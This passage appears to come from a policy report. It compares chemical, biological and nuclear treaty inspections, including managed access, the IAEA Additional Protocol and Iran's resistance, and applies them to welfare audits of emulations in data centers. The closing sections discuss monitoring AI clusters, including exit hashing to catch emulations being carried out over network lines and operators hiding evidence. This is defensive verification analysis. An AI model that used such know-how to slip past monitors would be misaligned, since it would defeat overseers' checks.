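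A research laboratory is different because its rooms vary and a violator needs only one or two of them. Some participants thought the inspectors had probably agreed to the wrong technique. Several argued that the team should first have walked through the whole building with the doors open, then picked five rooms to search in detail. A walk-through lets inspectors use what they know about laboratories. If it allowed them to rule out seven of the 15 rooms, and the one bad room was among the other eight, searching five of those eight at random would miss it 38 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent without the walk-through. If the bad room stood out enough to be among their first five choices, they would find it.

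Part X mentions looking into an enclosed space from its entrance as a way to show that the space is innocent. The inspected state could object that a walk-through gives inspectors a glimpse of every room, including those it most wants to protect, but a company could shroud its most sensitive equipment before the doors open. The state could also object that an informed choice would lead inspectors straight to a locked and guarded room, which may hold nothing worse than a valuable process. But the treaty does not require a lottery. Despite the technique's name, Part X has inspectors select a number of buildings "of their choice" and applies the same principle inside a sensitive building. The team accepted a stricter rule from Erehwon than the treaty required.

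### A test that answers only yes or no

In the same scenario, the inspectors ask to sample some drums that seem to contain chemical waste. Erehwon refuses but offers to let them sample the outflow of the waste-treatment plant instead, if they analyze it with "blinding" software. The inspectors find none of the most dangerous listed chemicals or their breakdown products.

The inspectors' main instrument is a gas chromatograph linked to a mass spectrometer. It separates a sample into its compounds, breaks up the molecules of each one, and records the masses of the pieces. Software then identifies each compound by comparing this pattern of masses, called a spectrum, with a library of known chemicals. Without restrictions, the instrument would also record identifying spectra of the company's own products. Blinding software prevents this by withholding part of the result. In 2002 the OPCW required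 inspectors to use this software at one of five levels, each hiding more than the one below. The inspectors negotiated the level with the inspected state.

At the fifth level, the software reports only whether the sample contains a chemical from Schedule 1, the list that includes the traditional warfare agents. It does not identify the chemical or show the spectrum. The chemist therefore cannot tell whether a match is exact or partial, so a "yes" might come from a harmless compound with a similar fingerprint. A "no" could mean that the sample is clean or that the instrument is broken, and the chemist cannot check the spectrum for sensible data, as they normally would. The team tests its equipment during the four to six hours it spends unpacking, calibrating and setting up the laboratory, but the instrument could still fail before the important sample goes in.

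The inspectors could not easily change levels on the same machine, so they needed a second machine to look more closely at a suspicious result. The workshop suggested that instead of blinding, they offer to do all analyses in front of the inspected state's representatives. This would restore the spectrum and let the company see which tests the inspectors ran. It would also let the inspectors see the company's chemistry, so the company would have to rely on them to keep it secret.

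Limiting tests to listed chemicals creates a larger gap, whatever the blinding level. The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, including agents that nobody had invented when governments drew up the lists. The software does not report unlisted compounds. To find a new agent, inspectors would have to send a sample to an outside laboratory, and they have to negotiate any sampling. A state can thus insist on a test that does not report some of the chemicals the treaty bans. Any inspectorate that agrees in advance on a short list of things to look for risks missing violations in the same way.

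### What happens to what the inspectors learn

Inspectors will see something confidential even when the host is careful. A separate part of the treaty, the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, governs how the OPCW handles it. Information that a state provides about itself is confidential if the state says so, and the Director-General can also classify information on his own judgment. The OPCW may ask for only the minimum it needs. Inspectors may not keep records of unrelated things they notice, and their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

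The annex also limits who can see the information and where it is kept. OPCW staff see confidential material only if they need it for their work, and the OPCW gives a state 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see material about activities on its territory. As far as possible, the OPCW stores its records in a form that does not identify the site. Photographs and plans that inspectors need only for one site can be locked up there. This is useful to any operator worried about leaks from the inspectorate, because its headquarters does not hold those files.

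Staff must sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The duty not to disclose continues after that, but according to the American analysis, negotiators expected most information to have lost much of its value within five years. That may be true of a chemical process but is less likely to be true of a brain scan, which would still contain somebody's memories.

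If a state alleges a leak, the OPCW's Director-General must investigate. He must discipline staff who broke the rules, and in serious cases he can waive their legal immunity, after which the injured state could sue or prosecute them. A Confidentiality Commission considers disputes between a state and the OPCW. The officials who prepared the organization's launch put the Commission's rules and the procedures for breaches into a single confidentiality policy, according to the OPCW's *Recommendations for Procedures to Be Followed in Case of Breaches* (2019).

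These remedies are designed for governments. A company whose process leaked would have to persuade its own government to complain, and it could not recover its losses from the OPCW, because the annex exempts the organization from liability for breaches by its staff. The negotiators preferred prevention to compensation, partly because member states would have had to pay any large award. That is reasonable for the member states, but it leaves a company with one very valuable secret bearing nearly all of the risk.

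### What practice inspections taught

Britain tested these arrangements while governments were still negotiating the treaty. In November 1990 the defence minister Archie Hamilton told Parliament that his ministry and the Foreign Office had completed six practice challenge inspections of government-owned sites over two years (Hansard 1990). He said no other country had started such practical work earlier. Officials had already sent the negotiators in Geneva an analysis of the results, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (United Kingdom 1990).

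John Walker of the Foreign Office presented the lessons of the British trials at the 2002 workshop. According to *Dr John R. Walker OBE*, a profile by the British defense institute RUSI, he took part in 70 inspection exercises for several treaties in his career, and played the chief inspector, the chief escort and the accuser's observer. According to the workshop's record, the British concluded that no building is too sensitive for some form of access, but access should not be unlimited, so careful preparation of the site is essential.

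Walker also advised hosts to be completely open wherever they have nothing to protect, because this makes their refusals elsewhere more believable. If they do not know an answer, they should find it out instead of guessing. Paperwork that companies already keep to satisfy domestic law may help answer the inspectors' questions. But in some trials, inspectors grew suspicious of an overeager host and felt that it was leading them. Inspectors should look for independent support for everything the host says, follow the records, and ask about anything that does not fit.

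Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had also held trial challenge inspections by 2002. Most of what these trials established concerns the protection of secrets. Hamilton described the British aims as testing whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its security interests, and drawing lessons for the negotiations. The aims he described did not include measuring how often a determined cheat would escape detection. The trials described at the workshop used about ten inspectors, though a large site might need three times as many. The hosts' attitudes also mattered. Some of the best opening briefings came from chemical companies during routine inspections, and some of the worst from American military sites in challenge exercises, where the hosts tended to say as little as possible. Companies may be easier to deal with than armies,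 but routine inspections are also less adversarial than challenge inspections, which involve an accusation.

The workshop's summary was more critical of managed access than the British list was. It said that people often wrongly present managed access as a "panacea" for the conflict between access and secrecy. Only the inspected state asks for it, and it offers inspectors "few if any benefits". Inspectors grow suspicious when the limits seem excessive.

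This is consistent with the British conclusion. "Some form of access" may be a glance from the doorway, which protects the building and lets the inspectors learn little. But the workshop understated what inspectors gain. Governments with secret military sites would probably not have accepted short-notice inspections anywhere in their territory without such protections, so the inspectors' realistic alternative was no access at all. Managed access at least commits the state to explaining itself by other means and puts its refusals on record.

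### The biological protocol

Drug companies had much to lose from inspections, because a few cells taken from a production line might be enough to make the product elsewhere. An emulation that someone could copy and run poses a similar problem, so the failure of biological inspections is a useful precedent.

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, has no formal verification system. In 1994 its members agreed to negotiate a supplementary protocol to strengthen it. The drafts came to include declarations, visits and investigations. American drug and biotechnology companies pressed for strong managed access, and the protections under discussion closely followed those in the chemical treaty.

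Real visits had given both sides reasons for doubt. Under an arrangement with Russia, British and American teams visited four Soviet biological sites in 1991 and four more Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, but their hosts kept them out of key areas. In return, the Russians visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana in February 1994. The State Department coordinated that visit poorly, and the industry came away more wary of foreign inspectors. The visits showed that a host could use restrictions to frustrate an inspection and that companies might feel exposed during one, but none was a fair test of a well-prepared inspection with agreed protections.

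The negotiations collapsed after the United States withdrew its support on July 25, 2001. A government review had found 37 serious problems in the draft, according to the American nonprofit NTI. Officials concluded that the protocol would endanger trade secrets and legitimate biodefense research, yet would not stop countries from acquiring biological weapons. Other participants thought the draft was flawed but struck a reasonable balance. Managed access helps explain why the two American complaints are compatible. Each restriction that protected a company also made inspections less likely to catch violators, which gave skeptics in Washington another reason to think them useless. Even with the restrictions, companies still faced some risk.

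Trade secrets were therefore a contributing cause, but probably not the decisive one. American defense and intelligence agencies had their own secret biodefense research to protect, and the government, not the industry, decided to reject the draft. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have failed even if Washington had stayed. Every government had to agree to the text, and the 1994 mandate included demands that Western states could not accept. Russia wanted the text to define terms and set permitted quantities of germs, which could have given a hidden weapons program legal cover. It also proposed at first that only the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, could authorize an investigation. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an effort to dismantle export controls. Developing countries also wanted technical-assistance visits to take priority over arms-control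 visits, which might have left no room for arms-control visits in a busy year.

Ward attributes motives to Russia and others that they would certainly dispute, and his prediction cannot be tested because the talks never reached that point. Still, the obstacles he describes were in the negotiating texts, and better protection for drug companies would not have removed them. Those who blame the industry alone have to explain how negotiators would have agreed on the rest.

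Some in the industry thought its secrets could be protected. In November 2004, three years after the protocol had failed, CSIS (2004), a Washington research center, published plans for trial inspections. It had developed them with more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers. They wanted to test an earlier expert group's proposal against the prevailing view that nobody could monitor the biological treaty effectively without compromising trade or defense secrets. Dando and Whitby (2025) think that rapid progress on the treaty is still unlikely, but that strengthening it will probably require declarations, visits and inspections similar to those of the chemical treaty.

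## How does the nuclear agency's complementary access work, and what happens when a state resists?

An Additional Protocol is an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information about a state's nuclear work and lets its inspectors visit more places. The IAEA calls these extra visits complementary access. Inspectors give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. The state can use managed access to protect its secrets, but it may not prevent the inspectors from reaching "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. If a state resists, the IAEA can report it to its 35-member Board of Governors, which can take the matter to the UN Security Council. Neither step guarantees that inspectors will get in, as Iran has shown since 2021.

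### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. Inspectors had been visiting Iraq's Al Tuwaitha research center, where it had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been separating plutonium, converting uranium and testing enrichment equipment in other buildings there. Iraq also had larger plants at undeclared sites around the country.

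*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history prepared at Brookhaven National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy, traces most of the failure to the rules. Under the model agreement of the early 1970s, which is still the basis of NPT inspections, inspectors on a routine visit could go only to agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities. They could check that a state's declaration was correct, meaning that everything on the list was there, but had little means of checking that it was complete.

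The older agreement also exempted a lot from reporting. Iraq produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate that it didn't have to report because the material was not yet pure enough. It also didn't have to report workshops that made centrifuge parts, because they handled no nuclear material. It could even legally build an entire plant without telling the IAEA until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

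The agreement let inspectors request "special inspections" of other locations, but governments came to see these as confrontational. At least one government suspected the Iraqi enrichment site at Tarmiya before the war, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up such a tip without much stronger evidence.

North Korea refused when the IAEA asked for a special inspection. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single batch. Samples from its equipment pointed to several batches, and American satellite images showed two structures that looked like disguised waste stores. North Korea called them military sites and refused to let inspectors in. The IAEA's Board demanded access within three months, North Korea threatened to leave the NPT, and the Security Council failed to make it comply. The IAEA had previously carried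 out only one special inspection, in Romania, whose new government had requested it. Asking for one without the host's invitation amounted to an accusation, as it did with challenge inspections.

A committee of IAEA member states negotiated the Model Additional Protocol between July 1996 and April 1997, and the IAEA's Board approved it that May. It is the template for the protocol that each state concludes with the IAEA. Under such a protocol, inspectors can visit unexpected places as a normal part of their work.

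### Where inspectors may go

Under Articles 4 to 6 of the Model Protocol, the grounds for a visit and what inspectors may do both depend on the type of place.

| Place | Grounds for access | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on the site of a declared nuclear facility | To check that nothing there is undeclared | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals |
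| Mines, ore plants, and places with exempted nuclear material or certain waste | To check that nothing there is undeclared | Look around, count and measure material, take samples, use radiation detectors, read records about the material |
| Closed-down facilities | To confirm that they are closed down | The same as on the site of a declared facility |
| Declared research and manufacturing without nuclear material | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, read production and shipping records |
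| Anywhere else in the state | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples and, if these do not settle the matter, look around and use radiation detectors |

Inspectors usually take an environmental sample by swiping a surface, and a laboratory then searches the swipe for traces of nuclear material. The IAEA first used the method in Iraq, where it could analyze single particles.

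Inspectors don't need grounds for suspicion to visit the first three types of place. At Tuwaitha, they could have asked to see the building next door without any. But Article 4 bars the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it has to choose which places to visit. For the last two types, the IAEA must have a question about the state's declaration or have found an inconsistency in it. It must let the state explain first unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

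The IAEA can base its questions on information from any source. During the negotiations, South Korea proposed that only the state's own information and earlier visits could justify environmental sampling outside declared nuclear locations. According to the second volume of the Brookhaven history, by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), the IAEA's staff objected that this would exclude public sources, and no other state supported the idea. A newspaper article or another government's satellite image can therefore lead to a visit. But the request comes from the IAEA, so no government has to accuse another in public. This may be the most useful difference from a challenge inspection.

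The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how the agency's staff set priorities. They identify the routes a state could take to obtain material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. They give more attention to faster routes and more sensitive materials. For steps a state would take in secret, they rely particularly on complementary access, along with analysis at headquarters.

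If a state is "unable" to open a place of the last two types, it must make every reasonable effort, without delay, to satisfy the IAEA by other means. The chemical treaty requires much the same effort. The IAEA's rules allow no such alternative for the site of a declared facility.

### How much warning?

The IAEA must give written notice, usually at least 24 hours ahead, stating the reasons for the visit and the planned activities. If inspectors are already on a site for a routine inspection or to check a facility's design, the agency can ask to see any other place on that site at two hours' notice, or less "in exceptional circumstances". By comparison, a state facing a challenge inspection at an undeclared site can take up to five days to let inspectors in.

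The IAEA's staff had wanted no notice for places on a site they were already visiting. Japan, Belgium, Egypt and Germany proposed 24 hours' notice everywhere. Some of the resistance was practical, because the officials escorting the inspectors might not have the keys to a building that contained no nuclear material. The staff agreed that some notice was reasonable for a building next door that nobody used daily, but said an inspector who asked what was behind a door in a control room should not have to wait a day.

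Other governments wanted more notice. Algeria asked for at least 36 hours at every location and Egypt for 48, while Syria and Saudi Arabia later suggested 48 or even 72. The IAEA could already carry out some routine inspections unannounced, so these proposals would have given states more notice of complementary access than of those inspections. Germany eventually drafted the compromise of 24 hours with a shorter period on sites, and Australia and Japan added the two-hour minimum and its exception. Japan understood "exceptional" to mean something like "hot pursuit". The IAEA's staff thought that sounded too dramatic and wanted the exception to cover cases where an inspector simply saw something puzzling. The text leaves the IAEA to decide which cases are exceptional.

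Field trials supported the shorter period. The staff told the committee that in 35 cases inspectors on a site had asked for very quick access to other places there, and in 34 of them they got in within 15 minutes. This is good evidence that two hours is practical for an honest host, but much weaker evidence about a dishonest one, since the states in the trials had agreed to take part and presumably had nothing to hide.

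### Who approves a new technique?

Many governments worried about a phrase in Article 6 that lets inspectors use "other objective measures" besides those listed. Algeria, Argentina, Belgium, Egypt, Slovakia and Spain wanted every new technique to require the inspected state's agreement. Slovakia feared that unfamiliar equipment might harm health or property. Algeria, Egypt and Iran argued that states would trust the results only if they knew the method. The United States wanted the only condition to be proof that a technique worked. It warned against involving the Board, which had approved new technologies only twice before. Germany preferred Board approval because it thought it unacceptable for inspectors to use a method in some countries but not others.

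Germany largely got its way. The IAEA must show that a technique is feasible, submit it to the Board and consult the state, but it doesn't need the state's consent. The negotiators also understood that the Board "agrees" if nobody objects, so no formal vote is needed. Welfare inspectors would need a similar way to adopt new techniques, since methods for examining emulations would presumably keep changing after legislators wrote the rules.

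At places the state has not declared, however, inspectors need the state's agreement to use anything beyond environmental sampling, observation and radiation detectors, so they have the fewest tools where they are most likely to arrive with a specific suspicion.

Algeria also proposed that inspectors always take three samples: one for the IAEA, one for the state to analyze itself, and one in reserve in case of contamination or a dispute. The staff replied that they already did this. The third sample is a simple protection for both sides, because neither has to accept the other's laboratory work on trust.

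### Secrets, and the limit on hiding them

Article 7 allows managed access for three purposes: to stop the spread of "proliferation sensitive information", to meet safety or physical protection requirements, and to protect "proprietary or commercially sensitive information". Physical protection means guarding nuclear material against theft or attack.

Germany argued for the first purpose with the example of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Since the late 1950s, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States had agreed to keep the technology classified, and Germany considered this one of the most effective measures ever taken against the spread of nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors come from many countries, so showing them a centrifuge in detail could help spread the technology.

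States tried to add much broader grounds for managed access. Germany proposed "classified" information, Mexico "confidential or restricted" information, and Australia national security. The Netherlands objected that a state could classify anything it liked. The United States, which had used managed access in arms-control inspections with the Soviet Union, warned against making everything subject to it. Australia later decided that "national security" was open to too many interpretations, and the committee left it out. The chemical treaty, by contrast, explicitly protects national security.

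A state still has wide discretion, because it decides for itself what is commercially sensitive. But Article 7 sets a limit that the chemical treaty lacks. The arrangements "shall not preclude the Agency from conducting activities necessary" for credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there, or for resolving questions about the state's declaration. For example, a company could cover a machine but could not stop inspectors from swiping the floor around it if they judged that necessary.

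Germany objected that nobody can establish the absence of something. The staff answered that they did not claim to do this for a whole country, but that it should be possible at a specific location. The United States suggested adding the word "credible", which makes the test confidence rather than proof.

The text does not specify who decides what is necessary. Greece wanted to add that the IAEA does, but the chairman thought this superfluous because everyone already understood it. Rosenthal and colleagues regard the record as explicit that the IAEA decides. A resisting state could still argue that the text doesn't say so, so any future welfare treaty should specify who decides.

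The committee also left open how two sides can negotiate managed access with only two hours' notice. States may mark sensitive places in their declarations in advance, and did so easily in the field trials. South Africa thought it impractical to keep such a list up to date for every building, so the list is optional.

### How the United States protects private firms

American companies have more detailed protections. *Scope and conduct of complementary access*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR) as of July 2026, bars any visit without a host team of US government officials, who stay with the inspectors throughout.

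The company may start with a briefing of up to an hour on safety, security and layout. The leader of the host team consults the company, then decides which areas the inspectors can look at. The team may remove papers and shroud equipment, as a host may under the chemical treaty. If this prevents the inspectors from fully achieving their aims, the team must make "every reasonable effort" to provide another way to achieve them.

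Some records are normally off limits:

- financial data other than production data
- sales and marketing data other than shipments
- prices
- personnel files
- patent data
- environmental and workplace-safety records
- research data that the company did not have to report

The host team's leader can release any of these if the purpose of the visit requires it. Inspectors can communicate freely with their headquarters, but they need the host team's consent before they remove or transmit a document, photograph or sample. The US government won't seek access to a company for environmental sampling until the President has told Congress that he has decided to permit it.

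This arrangement helps companies, which do not have to face foreign inspectors alone and can make their case before officials decide what to shroud. But the host team also decides much of what the inspectors see, and "every reasonable effort" is closer to the loose wording of the chemical treaty than to the firm limit in Article 7. If a welfare inspectorate adopted the same list of records, an operator of emulations could start by classifying most of what the inspectors needed as research or personnel data.

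The American rules have also never been needed to expose a secret bomb program, because the NPT recognizes the United States as a nuclear-weapon state. According to NTI (2021), the American protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance and serves mainly to help the IAEA develop better tools and techniques for use in other countries. The rules are therefore a better guide to how a government can reassure its companies than to how inspectors can find a violation.

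### How many states have agreed, and with what result?

About 90 states had Additional Protocols in force in March 2009. By June 30, 2025, the number had risen to 144, and another 47 states had safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force. EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, reported that Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, which would raise the total to at least 146 if no state has left.

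For a state with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, the IAEA can reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Its staff must first evaluate everything they know about the state, carry out whatever complementary access they need, and settle every open question. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 47 of 82 such states for 2007 and 75 of 137 for 2024. The European statement of 2026 also gave 75, with 63 more still under evaluation, which does not mean they are accused of anything. The share of states with the broader conclusion has stayed a little over half, partly because states keep joining and each evaluation takes time.

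The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. Its public summary gives no separate number for complementary access, so these figures do not show how often inspectors use it or how often states delay them.

### When a state resists

Some states eventually yield to inspectors. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 without mentioning that it had built nuclear weapons, but it let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary. The inspectors asked about a test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle repairs. Their questions contributed to South Africa's decision in 1993 to disclose that it had built and dismantled six weapons. This was a favorable case for inspection because South Africa had already chosen to give up the weapons.

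Iran is the hardest case so far. It signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and applied it voluntarily until 2006 and again from 2016, under its nuclear deal with six world powers. In early 2019, inspectors used complementary access to take samples at Turquzabad, an undeclared location near Tehran. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two more undeclared places, which it calls Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused. The Board called on Iran to cooperate in June, and inspectors got in during August and September, about seven months after the request rather than after the usual 24 hours' notice.

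Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at all three places. The IAEA also saw signs of sanitization, the removal of traces before inspectors can find them. At Marivan, satellite images showed activity consistent with sanitization from July 2019. Environmental sampling evidently found traces that the cleaning had missed. But inspectors could not tell from the particles who had used the uranium or where the rest of it went, and the IAEA spent years asking Iran for credible answers. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board in June 2025 that until Iran helped resolve these issues, the IAEA could not give assurance that the Iranian program was exclusively peaceful.

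Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors have had no complementary access anywhere in the country since, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). They also lost access to the workshops that make and test centrifuges, so they no longer know how many centrifuges Iran has.

In June 2025 the IAEA began to lose its older, routine inspections as well. On June 12 its Board found Iran in breach of its basic safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the attacks on June 22, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. Iran's president then signed a law suspending cooperation, although the IAEA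 maintains that a state cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

Inspectors regained some access in late August, when they went back to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming work, but Iran ended that agreement on November 20, the day the Board passed another resolution against it. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the Board's November meeting were at Bushehr. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities that the attacks had spared. The one they had not visited was a power plant in the early stages of construction. They had also not visited any of the eight damaged facilities that they knew about, or the new plant at Isfahan. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again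 on February 28.

Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), it also raised concerns about confidentiality, citing an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program. These fears have some basis, because an accurate account of what survived the bombing could help someone plan the next attack. But the IAEA had offered to take Iran's security concerns into account, and Iran has also refused to provide the written reports on the damaged sites that its agreement requires. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this "stonewalling".

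Inspectors could still check material and equipment directly at the places they entered. They confirmed, for example, that as of late December 2025 nobody was separating plutonium at the Tehran research reactor or a nearby isotope laboratory. In commercial satellite images, they saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored enriched uranium, and activity at the Natanz and Fordow enrichment sites, but they could not tell what the activity was for.

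The inspectors' last estimate of Iran's stockpile, dated June 13, 2025, was 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. They had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60 percent material. After that date they could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, in what form, or where, although the IAEA aims to check such material every month. They also did not know where the new Isfahan plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

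So far, the formal consequences of this have been a withheld conclusion and more resolutions. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the other three Western powers, noted that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the declared material it had been unable to verify. The war makes Iran a poor test of how inspections alone would have worked after June 2025. But the seven-month delay of 2020 and the suspension of 2021 came before the war, and neither had much to do with managed access. Iran kept inspectors out altogether, so the limit in Article 7 never applied. In November 2026 the Associated Press was still citing the figure of 440.9 kilograms, some 17 months after inspectors could last check it.

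## Which of these procedures would still work in a data center?

Procedures that check hardware would still work. Inspectors could count an operator's chips, compare serial numbers with an inventory, seal equipment and watch the exits. But they would learn little from these checks about how the operator treats its emulations. Sampling would lose most of its value, because a deleted computation may leave no residue. Chemical plants may shroud their computers, but a data center could not be allowed to, because a welfare inspector has to examine the computers there. A notice period that is short for a factory would be very long for an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed.

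Nobody seems to have studied welfare inspections of data centers. The nearest research is on how governments could verify an agreement to limit AI development. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods, including short-notice inspections like those under the chemical weapons treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon dozens of methods could be ready. Both studies are about forbidden AI training, so applying their findings to emulations is an inference.

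| Procedure | Data-center counterpart | Does it keep its purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Site perimeter | A line around the hall and its network connections | Partly: it encloses the machines, but emulations can run elsewhere |
| Short notice | The same notice, plus an order to pause | Only with the pause |
| Exit monitoring | Checks at the doors and on the network cables | Yes against moving emulations, no against deleting them |
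| Shrouding | Covering racks and logging off | No: it hides the evidence |
| Seals | Seals on servers and stored records | Yes, for things that should not change |
| Sampling | Recordings of current activity | Only for the present |
| Records audit | Inventories and logs of every run | Yes, if the operator cannot rewrite them |

### Machines, seals and exits

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a visit to check that a company still has the restricted American chips it bought. The company uploads its documents in advance. An auditor then checks the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the inventory, and writes a report listing the chips verified, any discrepancies and proposed corrections. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could be counting chips within a year, though they warn that basic serial numbers would not stop someone determined to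 cheat.

In a welfare audit, the hardware count would tell inspectors the maximum number of emulations a hall can run. If the hardware could run 1,000 emulations at human speed and the records show 800, inspectors would ask what the other machines were doing. The operator could reply that its software is less efficient than they think, and inspectors would need the efficiency figure the operator most wants to hide to test that claim. Inspectors also could not use the count to tell whether an emulation is working or resting, because it occupies the same hardware either way.

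Seals suit things that should not change. Wasil and colleagues cite the IAEA's seals, which carry unique identifiers and show whether anyone has tampered with nuclear material. A seal on a running server would show that nobody had swapped the parts, but the software could change without breaking the seal. Seals would be more useful on machines that the operator says are switched off, and on drives that hold old records. An inspector could seal a drive, leave it at the site, and come back if a question arose.

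Exit monitoring has to cover both doors and cables. Scher and Thiergart expect joint monitoring of the doors could be in place in under two years. For the cables, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every line between a data center and the outside world. It would compute a hash of the traffic, a short string that would change if anyone altered the data but does not reveal the content. Inspectors would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. Inspectors could later demand any part of the data and check it against the hashes. The design still needs testing on real equipment, but the researchers expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

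A device that monitors outgoing data might catch an escape more reliably than watching the gates does at a chemical plant. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections. If an emulation stored one byte for each connection, it would take more than two hours to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second line, a typical speed for a data center. One line could then carry away only five emulations in 12 hours. But the device would have to be in place before the site received notice of an inspection, which limits it to declared sites. Inspectors would also need to be able to search people and personal cars on the way out, because a storage drive fits in a pocket.

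Cankaya and colleagues' device is meant to stop a cheat from getting the results of secret AI work out of the building. Keeping the results inside would make most such work pointless, but it would not directly stop the work. But mistreatment harms an emulation whether or not anything leaves the building, and a report written by an exhausted emulation may look the same as one by a rested emulation.

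### Two hours' notice is 83 days

To find how long an emulation waits, multiply the clock time by its speed. At an assumed 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, the treaty periods become:

| Clock time | What the treaties use it for | Time for the emulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | The IAEA's notice for another place on a site it is already visiting | 83 days |
| 12 hours | The least warning of the location before challenge inspectors land | 500 days |
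| 24 hours | The IAEA's usual notice | 2.7 years |
| 84 hours | The longest challenge inspection without an extension | 9.6 years |
| 108 hours | The latest entry to an undeclared site after landing | 12.3 years |

If an emulation ran at about 1,000 times human speed, the 12 hours' warning and the 108 hours would together last almost 14 years for it. An emulation that someone was hurting when the operator was notified could wait that long for help. Shorter notice would not solve this. In the IAEA's field trials, inspectors already on a site nearly always got into other places there within 15 minutes, which would still be about ten days for the emulation. Slower emulations would experience a shorter wait. At the 1/120 speed of the Fudan simulation, an emulation would experience 108 hours as 54 minutes.

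Speed matters less for concealment, because deleting a file takes the same clock time however fast the emulations run. A dishonest operator would benefit from speed mainly by having emulations work on the cover-up, since a fast team would have 500 subjective days to prepare its story before the inspectors landed.

A better remedy may be to pause the emulations. They do not experience a pause, so a treaty could require the operator to pause them on receiving notice and keep them paused until inspectors arrived. This would also preserve the evidence. But in a 12-hour pause the operator would lose 500 days of work from each emulation, so a rival could do real damage with a groundless request. Under Part X of the chemical treaty, by contrast, exit monitoring may not "unreasonably hamper or delay" a site's normal operation. An operator might also swap a mistreated emulation for a rested copy before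 obeying. The electricity meter would show that activity in the hall had stopped, but not which emulations were in it.

### When the computers are the evidence

Part X, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets a site shroud its computers and log them off. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still see the tanks and pipes, but inspectors who accepted the same terms at a data center could spend all 84 hours of the inspection there and confirm only that it contained computers. Switching the machines off would be worse, because it could erase the current state of every emulation held in their working memory.

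*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors visit only the largest AI computing clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring equipment. They would learn few secrets because they could do this without examining the computations themselves. This could work for emulations too, but only if someone first built a monitor that recorded how an operator treats them.

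The chemical treaty's test of relevance would also fail. It protects information "not related to chemical weapons", which works at most plants because inspectors can learn little from a weedkiller recipe about whether the company also makes nerve agent. The distinction is less clear for emulations. If an operator has found a setting that suppresses the feeling of tiredness, that setting may be both the company's most valuable trade secret and the reason its emulations never ask for rest. Code that quickly restores a rested copy saves money and can hide overwork. The setting and the code would be legitimate secrets, but also evidence for a welfare audit.

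Auditors would still not need to see some secrets, such as supply contracts, prices and the design of the cooling system. The operator could also lock away a customer's files, but not an emulation's memories of working for that customer, because those memories include the hours it worked, which auditors would need to know.

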